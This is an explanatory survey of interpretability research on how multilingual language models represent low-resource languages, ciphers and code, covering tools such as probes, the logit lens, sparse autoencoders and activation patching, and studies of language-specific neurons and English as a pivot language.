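# How Language Models Represent Low-Resource Languages, Ciphers and Code

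## What does it mean for a model to represent a language?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, which contains many languages in very unequal amounts, along with computer code and arithmetic. The model processes all of these with the same set of learned numbers, called weights, and its intermediate results are also lists of numbers. To say that a model "represents" Yoruba, Python or a cipher is to claim that these intermediate results vary in some regular way with the language of the input or with what the input means.

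### From text to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the process to newcomers with the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is often a single token, but "Colosseum" is split into four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Text in a rare language or a cipher often breaks into many short pieces, which is called token fragmentation.

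Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones. The other part, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. A hidden state is the vector for a token after a given layer, and the representation space is the space of possible hidden states at that layer. In the example, the hidden state at "Tower" can contain information about "Eiffel", but not the reverse.

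After the last layer, the output layer turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the last hidden state, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix of the output layer. The likely next token is "Paris". The model appends it to the text and runs again to predict the token after that.

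The model receives no label for the language in this process. It has to infer the language from the tokens, and its hidden states must encode whatever it infers.

### Tools that read hidden states

**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two hidden states, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Between a sentence and its translation, it gives a rough measure of cross-lingual alignment, which is how similar the hidden states are for the same meaning in different languages. It can also show how spread out a single language's hidden states are. Meyer and Buys (2026) used it this way in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, averaging over 1,000 random pairs of tokens at each layer. Raw values are hard to compare across models. For example, Meyer and Buys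 found high similarity through most of the layers in Google's Gemma 3 family, a different pattern from Llama or Qwen. The measure also combines all the dimensions into one number, so it cannot show which of them matter for later layers.

A **probing classifier** is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the language of a sentence, from hidden states alone. Logistic regression is a common choice:

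P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe learns the direction w and the offset b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a probe may extract the information in a way unrelated to the model's own computation.

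The **logit lens** applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to see which tokens that state favours. In the *PatchLens* demonstration, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. A token that ranks first at one layer may no longer rank highly by the last, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token. The method also assumes that the output layer gives meaningful results for states it was not trained on. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, say this assumption may fail in early layers. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. *MicroLens* (2026) notes that researchers have used such readings to argue that multilingual models pass through English when processing other languages, a conclusion that remains disputed.

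**Sparse autoencoders** answer a problem with looking at single neurons, the individual units inside a layer. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things: Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the case of a neuron active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state z as a much longer list of numbers s, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list as ẑ. Its training minimises

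|z − ẑ|² + α · (sum of the entries of s)

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few entries. Each entry has its own direction in representation space, called a feature. If α is too high, information is lost, and if it is too low, the features are harder to interpret. Researchers name features by looking at the texts that activate them, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats even a convincingly named feature as only a candidate until an experiment shows that it affects behaviour.

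### Tools that change hidden states

A **steering vector** is a vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it generates text. They usually compute the mean hidden state over one set of examples (such as French sentences), subtract the mean over another (such as English sentences), and add the difference at a chosen strength. If the output switches to French, this shows that the direction can push the model towards French, but not that the model uses the same direction when it writes French without the added vector.

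Steering a model along a good direction is also not guaranteed to help. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) built vectors of this kind from cases where a model had detected a hazard and cases where it had missed one. The mechanistic methods it tested could not correct the model's errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect.

**Activation patching** moves a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues set it out in three steps:

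1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and save the hidden states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the transplanted state was enough to produce it in that context. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. The same procedure works between languages, with a French sentence as the source and an English one as the target. In **ablation**, researchers instead remove a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

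Patching and ablation come closest to testing what the model uses, but both have limits. A patch copies a whole vector, so it does not show which part of the vector caused the change in output. Ablation can make a component look dispensable because another component does the same job. Results from either method also hold only for the kind of input tested, which in this field is often a short prompt with a one-word answer.

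### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers have no agreed definition of a low-resource language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found criteria ranging from the number of speakers to money, computing tools and trained linguists. Data was the most common criterion, though papers differed on what kind of data was lacking. The survey argues against using data as the only criterion, which is reasonable when deciding what a community needs. For studying the inside of a model, it is more useful to define a low-resource language narrowly, as one with little text in the training data, however many people speak it.

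The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text is available in it. Yoruba has roughly 50 million speakers and Estonian little more than one million. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of web text in 419 languages. Its filtered version contains 239 million characters of Yoruba and 28.7 billion of Estonian, about 120 times as much.

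Researchers lean on collections like this because most developers do not publish their training mixtures. Meyer and Buys used MADLAD-400 to sort 30 languages into five tiers:

| Tier | Characters in MADLAD-400 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | over 200 billion | English, Spanish |
| High | over 5 billion | Estonian, Turkish |
| Medium | 500 million to 5 billion | Swahili, Hausa |
| Low | 100 to 500 million | Yoruba, Shona |
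| Very low | under 100 million | Oromo, Ewe |

This is a rough proxy, so a language's tier is more reliable than its exact rank. The pages date from August 2022 or earlier, and filtering can reorder the languages. The collection has more than twice as much Shona as Swahili before filtering (10.6 billion characters against 4.6 billion), but nine times as much Swahili as Shona afterwards. The character count also doesn't show what kind of text it counts. For many of the smallest languages, the samples that Kudugunta and colleagues audited contained only Bible translations.

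### Parallel sentences

To compare languages fairly, researchers need the same content in each, since otherwise a difference in hidden states might only reflect a difference in topic. Parallel sentences, which have the same meaning in different languages, mostly solve this problem, and they usually come from FLORES. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, took 3,001 sentences from English Wikipedia and had professionals translate them into 101 languages. A later edition covers 200, and the current one is called FLORES+. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports that other researchers found systematic faults in the sets for four African languages, so a low-resource language's hidden states can look unusual partly because its test sentences are faulty.

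The FLORES sentences may also have been in the models' training data. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) says that Bloomz, an open multilingual model, was explicitly trained on FLORES, but found no reported use of it for Llama 3.1. However, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which compiles earlier tests, marks FLORES as contaminated in all seven models with a result, including Llama 3.1 8B. *Cultivar* (2026) tested a different group of models for word-for-word recall and found no direct evidence of it, although two of them did much worse when the sentences were given new local details. Some models have probably been exposed to FLORES, but verbatim memorization is unproven. Either way, hidden states may be more cleanly structured for FLORES sentences than for new text.

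### Ciphers, code and other symbolic systems

Five other kinds of system come up in this research, and they differ in how much of a natural language they keep.

| System | Example | Natural grammar? | Natural vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | ROT-13, which shifts each letter 13 places: "Tower" becomes "Gbjre" | Yes | Yes, in new spelling |
| Encoding | Base64: "Tower" becomes "VG93ZXI=" | Yes, after decoding | Yes, after decoding |
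| Programming language | Python | No, it has its own | In part: English keywords, names and comments |
| Arithmetic notation | 36 + 59 = 95 | No, it has its own | No |
| Invented language | Esperanto | No, it has its own | No, though many roots are European |

A cipher is a rule that rewrites the characters of a text. An encoding is a public standard for writing text or data in other symbols. They differ partly in purpose, but the details of the rule have more effect on a model. ROT-13 always changes a given word in the same way and keeps the spaces, so the enciphered text still has recognisable words in their usual order. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, regardless of where words begin. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, "Tower" becomes roughly "BUb3dlci", whose first and last characters also encode parts of the neighbouring spaces.

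Invented languages range from Esperanto, which has a community of speakers, to a few dozen made-up words in an experiment. Esperanto text is not scarce. MADLAD-400 contains 1.7 billion characters of it, about seven times as much as Yoruba, though the auditors suspected that a good deal of it was machine-translated. MADLAD-400 can't be used to estimate how much code or arithmetic a model has seen, because its filters remove every page with a curly bracket and count sentences full of digits and symbols as suspect.

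### Three meanings of "shared"

When researchers write that two languages share a representation, they may mean any of three things.

- **Nearby location.** The hidden states for the two lie close together. Cosine similarity measures this.
- **Common components.** The same neurons or features are active on both. Activation records and sparse autoencoders can detect this.
- **Common causal use.** The model carries out the same computation for both, so that a state or component from one does the same job in the other. Only an intervention, such as patching or ablation, can test this.

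Two hidden states can be close together without later layers using them in the same way. Suppose hidden states had three dimensions and a later layer depended only on the third. The states (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but give the later layer opposite inputs. The states (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a similarity of about 0.01 but give it the same input. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so both cases are possible.

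Real models show a similar gap. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the language of the same hidden states in two ways, by the language cluster they most resembled and by the tokens they decoded to, and the two estimates often differed. Meyer and Buys changed the geometry of hidden states by training models further on African languages with a penalty on cosine similarity. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the average similarity in the final layer fell by 0.691 with the penalty and by 0.004 with ordinary further training, but the average scores on a set of African-language tests were 25.3% and 25.2%. The experiment shows that hidden states can change a lot with very little effect on what the model can do, though it is only indirect evidence about sharing between languages because it altered the spread within each language rather than the distance between them.

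Shared components also don't show that a model processes one kind of input as another. For example, one neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, but this doesn't mean the model processes Korean as a web protocol.

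## How are languages arranged inside a multilingual model?

A multilingual model has to encode which language a text is in, or it might continue a Yoruba sentence in English. It also benefits from representing the Yoruba and English words for "dog" similarly, since most of what it learned about dogs came from English text. It can do both because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so some directions in representation space can encode the language while others encode the meaning.

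### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had only three dimensions, and a model represented four words like this:

| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, −3) |
| cat | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, −3) |

The first two numbers encode the animal and the third encodes the language. The distance from the Yoruba word for "dog" is about 1.4 to the Yoruba word for "cat" and 6 to the English word "dog". Cosine similarity gives the same ranking, with 0.9 for the Yoruba word for "cat" and −0.8 for the English word "dog". Someone looking only at nearest neighbours would conclude that the model sorts words by language and does not link the two words for "dog".

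The picture changes after subtracting each language's centroid, which is the mean of its hidden states. The English centroid is (0.5, 0.5, 3) and the Yoruba one is (0.5, 0.5, −3). Subtracting them gives:

| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| cat | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The English and Yoruba vectors for "dog" are now identical, and so are the vectors for "cat". Adding the difference between the centroids, (0, 0, −6), to the original English "dog" vector also aligns the two languages, since it gives exactly the original Yoruba one. A later layer that uses only the first two numbers of the original vectors would process both "dog" vectors identically, and a layer that uses the third could still select Yoruba words for the output.

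This is an ideal case. In a real model, the gap between two languages could vary from word to word, and subtracting the centroids would leave the two words for "dog" at different points. Researchers have to measure how close real models come to the ideal.

### Early evidence: multilingual BERT and XLM-R

The first evidence came from multilingual BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Its developers trained it on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without language labels or paired translations. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it further to label parts of speech in one language and then tested it in another. After training on labelled Urdu, which uses Arabic script, the model labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although it had never seen a labelled word in Hindi's script.

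Transfer from English to Japanese reached only 49%. The change of script can't be the whole reason, since transfer to Bulgarian, which is written in Cyrillic, reached 87%. Pires and colleagues suspected word order. Average accuracy was 82% for transfer between languages that, like English, put the verb between subject and object, but 67% for transfer from those languages to ones that put the verb last.

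They also ran the centroid test from the worked example on real text. They took 5,000 sentences with their translations, averaged the hidden states of the tokens in each sentence, and computed the mean difference between the English and German vectors. Then they added this difference to each English sentence's vector and looked for the closest German one. In all but the lowest layers, this found the correct translation more than half the time, compared with about once in 5,000 tries for random guessing. English with Russian and Urdu with Hindi gave similar results. A single shift therefore captures much, but not all, of the difference between two languages.

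In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied the arrangement in more detail in XLM-R, another model that fills in missing words. For each of 88 languages, they computed the centroid and the directions in which the hidden states varied most. These define the language's subspace, a flat region that passes through the centroid. The median subspace used 335 of 768 possible directions.

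To find out whether the subspaces mattered to the model, they moved each hidden state at a given layer to the closest point in some subspace and measured how much worse the model's predictions became:

- **The language's own subspace:** predictions became only slightly worse, so the subspace holds most of what the model needs for that language.
- **Another language's subspace:** predictions became much worse.
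- **Another language's subspace, shifted to pass through the text's own centroid:** in the middle layers, predictions were only moderately worse than with the language's own subspace.

In the middle layers, languages differ mostly in where their subspaces are and much less in how those subspaces are oriented. When Chang and colleagues compared the centred subspaces in layers 6 to 11, the average difference was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees, or to stretching each direction by a factor of less than 1.6.

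The centroids also affect what the model produces. When the researchers shifted hidden states from one language's centroid to another's and projected them onto the new language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the new language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. The share from the original language fell from 75% to 21%.

Finally, the researchers searched for individual axes. The axes that best separated the languages grouped them roughly by family and stayed nearly the same from layer 5 to layer 9. The languages overlapped along other axes, which separated nouns from verbs and adjectives, or early tokens from late ones. This overlap is weaker evidence for shared meaning than the dog and cat example might suggest, because it involves part of speech and position rather than word meaning. Also, 52 of the 88 languages were Indo-European and only two were African, which the researchers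 say may make languages look more alike than they are.

### Language-specific neurons

A different approach is to look for the parts of a model that respond to a particular language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they found the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero, written p_k. They rescaled these shares to add up to one and took the entropy:

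q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

LAPE = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + … + q_n log q_n)

The score is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. Here are three imaginary neurons, with natural logarithms:

| Neuron active on | English tokens | French tokens | Yoruba tokens | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly French | 6% | 60% | 9% | 0.64 |
| English and French | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.69 |
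| All three | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |

For the mostly French neuron, the rescaled shares are 0.08, 0.80 and 0.12. The neuron that responds to both English and French scores almost as low, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method counts such neurons as language-specific too. A neuron that is rarely active could also get a low score, so Tang and colleagues took the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons and kept only those that were active often enough on at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the threshold was more than 51.5% of tokens.

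They then set one language's neurons to zero and asked LLaMA-2 open-ended questions in six languages. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. These are the scores for four of the languages:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
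| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language was damaged most by removing its own neurons, and removing random neurons made little difference. But the name "language-specific" is too strong for some of these neurons. Removing the Spanish set damaged French almost as much as removing the French set, and about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

The damage also seems to affect form more than content. In one example, the model without its Simplified Chinese neurons still described climbing Mount Everest, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. Conversely, raising the activation of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level increased the share of replies in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

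Most of the neurons were near the beginning and end of the network. The second layer had about 7,000 and each of the last four had over 1,000, compared with about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. The similarity between translated sentences was instead highest in the middle layers. Results like these led to the common view that a model converts many languages into a shared form in its early layers and back again in its late ones.

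English had only 836 language-specific neurons, while the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,000 each. Tang and colleagues guessed that a dominant language needs fewer, but their measure, LAPE, may be part of the reason. It records only whether an activation is above zero, so it misses neurons whose activations are negative for every language but distinctive for English.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of activation values and selects neurons whose activations for one language or a small group of languages differ from those for the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons with their average on other languages caused no measurable damage. Doing the same to the new method's English neurons raised the model's prediction error (its negative log-likelihood) on English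 Wikipedia by 1.47. Neurons specific to Chinese alone had hardly any effect, because 93% of the Chinese neurons selected by the new method also belonged to other languages, most often Japanese.

### Do language-specific neurons help transfer?

If these neurons are responsible for a model's ability in a language, adjusting them might improve that ability. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. They trained each model on a task in English, then tested it in another language with that language's neurons set to various fixed values. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Setting Llama's neurons to their average values changed accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Training only the language-specific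 neurons did not help either, and training randomly chosen ones gave similar results.

Mondal and colleagues also argue that setting the neurons to zero worsens text prediction but does little harm to task performance. Their results support this for the sentence-judgement task but not for question answering, where zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected in Llama reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. This may be because question answering requires the model to produce words in the language, while sentence judgement requires only a label.

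The experiments show that fixing these neurons at a constant value is a poor way to improve transfer. The neurons may still play a part in transfer, since a constant also erases whatever else a neuron encodes. Low-resource languages partly motivated the study, but Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese all have far more text than Ewe or Oromo.

Transfer may also depend on neurons that LAPE doesn't select. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move hidden states between language-specific regions and a shared one, and reports that many of them are not specific to any language. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) examines whether neurons shared by several languages could help transfer to low-resource ones. It also cites earlier work on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, in which similar languages did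 not always share many neurons, so the overlap between Chinese and Japanese may not be typical of similar languages.

### Language identity in a few features

Sparse autoencoder features may separate language identity more cleanly than single neurons do. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found such features with only about 100 sentences per language and no translations:

1. Run sentences in the target language through the model and keep the features that are active on every sentence.
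2. Do the same with sequences of random tokens.
3. Remove the features found with random tokens from the first set, since they respond to things like punctuation and spacing.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Wong and colleagues then removed the two strongest features at each layer by deleting the part of the hidden state along their directions. In the worked example, this would mean setting the third number to zero. Prediction error rose substantially for the target language and hardly at all for others, with larger effects in later layers. Adding the features back as steering vectors could make the model translate into a chosen language that the prompt did not name.

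English was again an exception, as removing its features had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues think English-specific information may be mixed in with general concepts. The filter could also contribute, because random tokens include many pieces of English words and may activate the English features the method is looking for.

### Grammatical features shared across languages

If a model is arranged as in the worked example, it should have features for language identity and also features that each respond to the same property in different languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for this second kind of feature, focusing on grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. They used Llama 3 8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages.

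For each property and language, the researchers trained a probe on hidden states from the middle layer, estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's answer, and kept the top 32. The overlap between languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct ones, was as high as 50%, or about 21 shared features between two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models, so it does not seem to require a balanced mix of training languages.

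To test whether the shared features mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama 3, this lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%.

This shows that the probes depend on shared features, but not necessarily that the model does. A second experiment tested the model's output. The researchers set a single feature, such as one for past tense, to a high value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. In many cases the translation changed as intended, for instance from present to past, and other grammatical properties usually stayed the same. The same feature worked in several languages, which is evidence that it affects the model's output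 in those languages and doesn't just activate in them.

The method worked better for some properties than for others. It required raising activations well above their natural values, which sometimes produced nonsense, and some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on the translations. The sparse autoencoders were also trained mostly on English text. Although they reconstructed activations from other languages well, they may have missed features that English doesn't use, which would make the overlap between languages look larger than it is.

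### Are the middle layers language-neutral?

Shared grammatical features in the middle layer, and few language-specific neurons there, fit the view that the middle layers are language-neutral. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, answer "everywhere". They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged each sentence's hidden states at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Then they checked which language centroid each sentence was closest to. If a layer encoded only meaning, the three versions of a sentence would be about equally close to each centroid. Instead, nearly every sentence was closest to the centroid of its own language:

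| Layer | Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With sentences from TED talks, the figures were slightly lower but never below 92% at any layer.

Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the hidden states. Its average F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Script probably explains some of the classifier's success. Thai, the only language in the set written in the Thai script, scored at least 0.99 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77.

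The centroid test is less reliable when the texts differ in kind from those used to compute the centroids. Martins and Dunn tried it on 70 short sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). They conclude that the model leans towards Spanish, but the results vary a lot by layer. At layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were closest to Portuguese. At layer 15, every sentence was closest to French, including those that came after a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence. The parallel sentences don't have this problem, because the centroids were computed from the same collection.

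For this model, the results rule out a strong version of the language-neutral view, in which the middle layers discard the language of the input. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the middle layers encode meaning in a similar way across languages but also retain the language. Martins and Dunn accept this possibility. The worked example fits the weaker version, because the meanings align perfectly even though all four words are closest to their own language's centroid and would score 100% on the centroid test.

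The centroid test also can't detect when alignment fails. Suppose the two Yoruba words swapped places, so that "dog" was (0, 1, −3) and "cat" was (1, 0, −3). The centroids would stay the same and the score would still be 100%, but subtracting the centroids would now match the Yoruba word for "dog" with "cat" and the Yoruba word for "cat" with "dog".

The neuron counts are also compatible with these results. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information about the language can persist through the middle layers even if few neurons there respond to it. Similarly, Chang and colleagues had earlier found that the axes separating languages in XLM-R hardly changed across the middle layers.

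One way to test the weaker view would be to subtract each language's centroid and then check whether a Spanish sentence lies closest to its Portuguese translation. Martins and Dunn standardised their vectors separately for each layer but not for each language, so the gaps between the centroids remained. Pires and colleagues ran a test of this kind on multilingual BERT, and the closest sentence was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. This suggests that the languages were aligned in those layers, though not as perfectly as in the example.

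## Do multilingual models work through English?

Most large language models learn from far more English than any other language. When researchers apply the logit lens to a model that is answering in French or Chinese, English words often appear in the middle layers before the answer does. English may therefore act as a pivot language, one through which the model processes other languages. Researchers hold three main positions on what the English words show.

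The simplest explanation is that the model translates the input into English, works out the answer and translates it back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a news article's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues for a more limited version, in which models choose the words that carry most of the meaning in a representation space close to English, then convert them into the output language.

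Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers use a concept space, where hidden states encode meaning with little dependence on the input language. English words appear because this space lies nearer to English than to other languages. The semantic hub hypothesis applies a similar idea to code and arithmetic.

Bayazit and colleagues argue that the apparent pivot through English comes partly from the measuring method, because different ways of reading the same hidden states give different results for which language the model is using.

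### The Llama 2 experiments

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7% of its training text, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers needed prompts with one obvious next token that clearly belonged to one language. They searched the model's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, found 139, and built three tasks from them:

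| Task | What the model has to do | Answer | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Give the Chinese for French "fleur" | 花 | flower |
| Repetition | Repeat the Chinese word 花 | 花 | flower |
| Cloze | Fill the gap in a Chinese sentence about something people give as a gift and find in gardens | 花 | flower |

Each prompt began with two or four completed examples to demonstrate the task. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer to the last position in the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the Chinese answer and its English equivalent.

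In the translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of the model showed the same order:

1. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability.
2. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then fell.
3. The Chinese word rose slowly, overtook the English one, and jumped in the last five layers.

During translation, the source-language word had zero probability throughout. A model translating "fleur" into Chinese therefore seemed to pass through "flower", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

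The repetition task is a useful check because copying a word requires no translation. English still came first in German, French and Russian, but the Chinese word rose as fast as the English one or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 13% of the Russian words.

### Why an English word may not mean English processing

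The logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that lines up with the vectors of output tokens. Wendler and colleagues measured the size of this part, which they call token energy:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u, v) over all pairs of tokens)

Here h is the hidden state, and u and v are output vectors of tokens. They also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. For translation into Chinese, the 70-billion-parameter model went through three phases:

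| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language with the highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | About 20% | None |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy was still low in the layers where English had the highest probability, so most of the hidden state had little to do with predicting the next token. Wendler and colleagues think the rest of the hidden state contains other information, such as the context and the target language. They conclude that the middle layers process concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages.

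They illustrate this with a three-dimensional sketch, and adding numbers to it shows how the effect could arise. Suppose the first number in a hidden state encodes the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second encodes the concept and the third encodes the context. Let the output vector be (−0.6, 0.8, 0) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "花". The concept part of the English vector is larger, which could result from training mostly on English. The logit lens multiplies each output vector with the hidden state to get a score:

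| Hidden state | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" |
|---|---|---|
| English word: (−6, 8, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Concept, slightly on the Chinese side: (0.5, 5, 8.6) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Chinese word: (8, 6, 0) | 0 | 10 |

The concept state is on the Chinese side of the language axis, but "flower" still gets the higher score. The third number makes up most of this state and affects neither score. The logit lens therefore ranks "flower" first both when the model has produced the English word and when it has only represented the concept. English words that appear while a model processes a cipher could likewise reflect either case.

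### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If the English words come from the training data, a model with a different mixture should show different words. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, tested this for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, they chose one model whose developers had taken an English-heavy model and trained it further on that language, and another whose developers had mixed the language with English from the start. These are the results for cloze prompts in Japanese:

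| Model | Training text | Words in the intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese | Japanese, with very little English |

The other languages mostly followed the same pattern. The exception was the French model Lucie, which sometimes gave English words a higher probability. Zhong and colleagues think this is because some of the English answers are also French words.

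The intermediate word can also be in a language other than English when neither the source nor the target is the model's main language. When LLM-jp-3 translated the French word "préparation" into Chinese, the logit lens showed the Japanese word 準備 before the Chinese word 准备. The models trained on a balanced mixture first favoured whichever of their main languages was closer to the source, then the one closer to the target, and finally the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade". Shared characters can't fully explain why Japanese words appeared, since the researchers picked word pairs that are written differently in Japanese and Chinese.

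*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, examined the last step, from the intermediate language to the target. The researchers ran translation prompts for 30 pairs of English and Japanese words through Swallow. They subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, where English words usually ranked first, from the one at layer 40, and averaged the differences. When they added this average to the state at layer 26, the top tokens became Japanese. The largest changes were in a small number of dimensions. Adding the average resembles the centroid shift in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, but the average covers everything that changes over 14 layers, which may include more than language.

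The dominant language may also influence the content of an answer. When Llama 2 was asked in Japanese when the school term starts in Japan, its intermediate layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. In the 2025 study, Zhong and colleagues also asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Llama 2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered "Japanese". The study had only 49 questions of this kind. A model could also make these errors without translating anything, because its training text contained more about the United States than about Japan.

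### Which words appear in English?

The experiments so far used prompts with a single correct answer. Schut and colleagues instead had four models write 720 sentences each, and checked for every word whether the logit lens had shown its English equivalent. For Mandarin, this happened for the following shares of words:

| Model | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% |
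| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 41% |

Aya 23, which had the lowest share, was also the model whose developers had trained it on the most languages.

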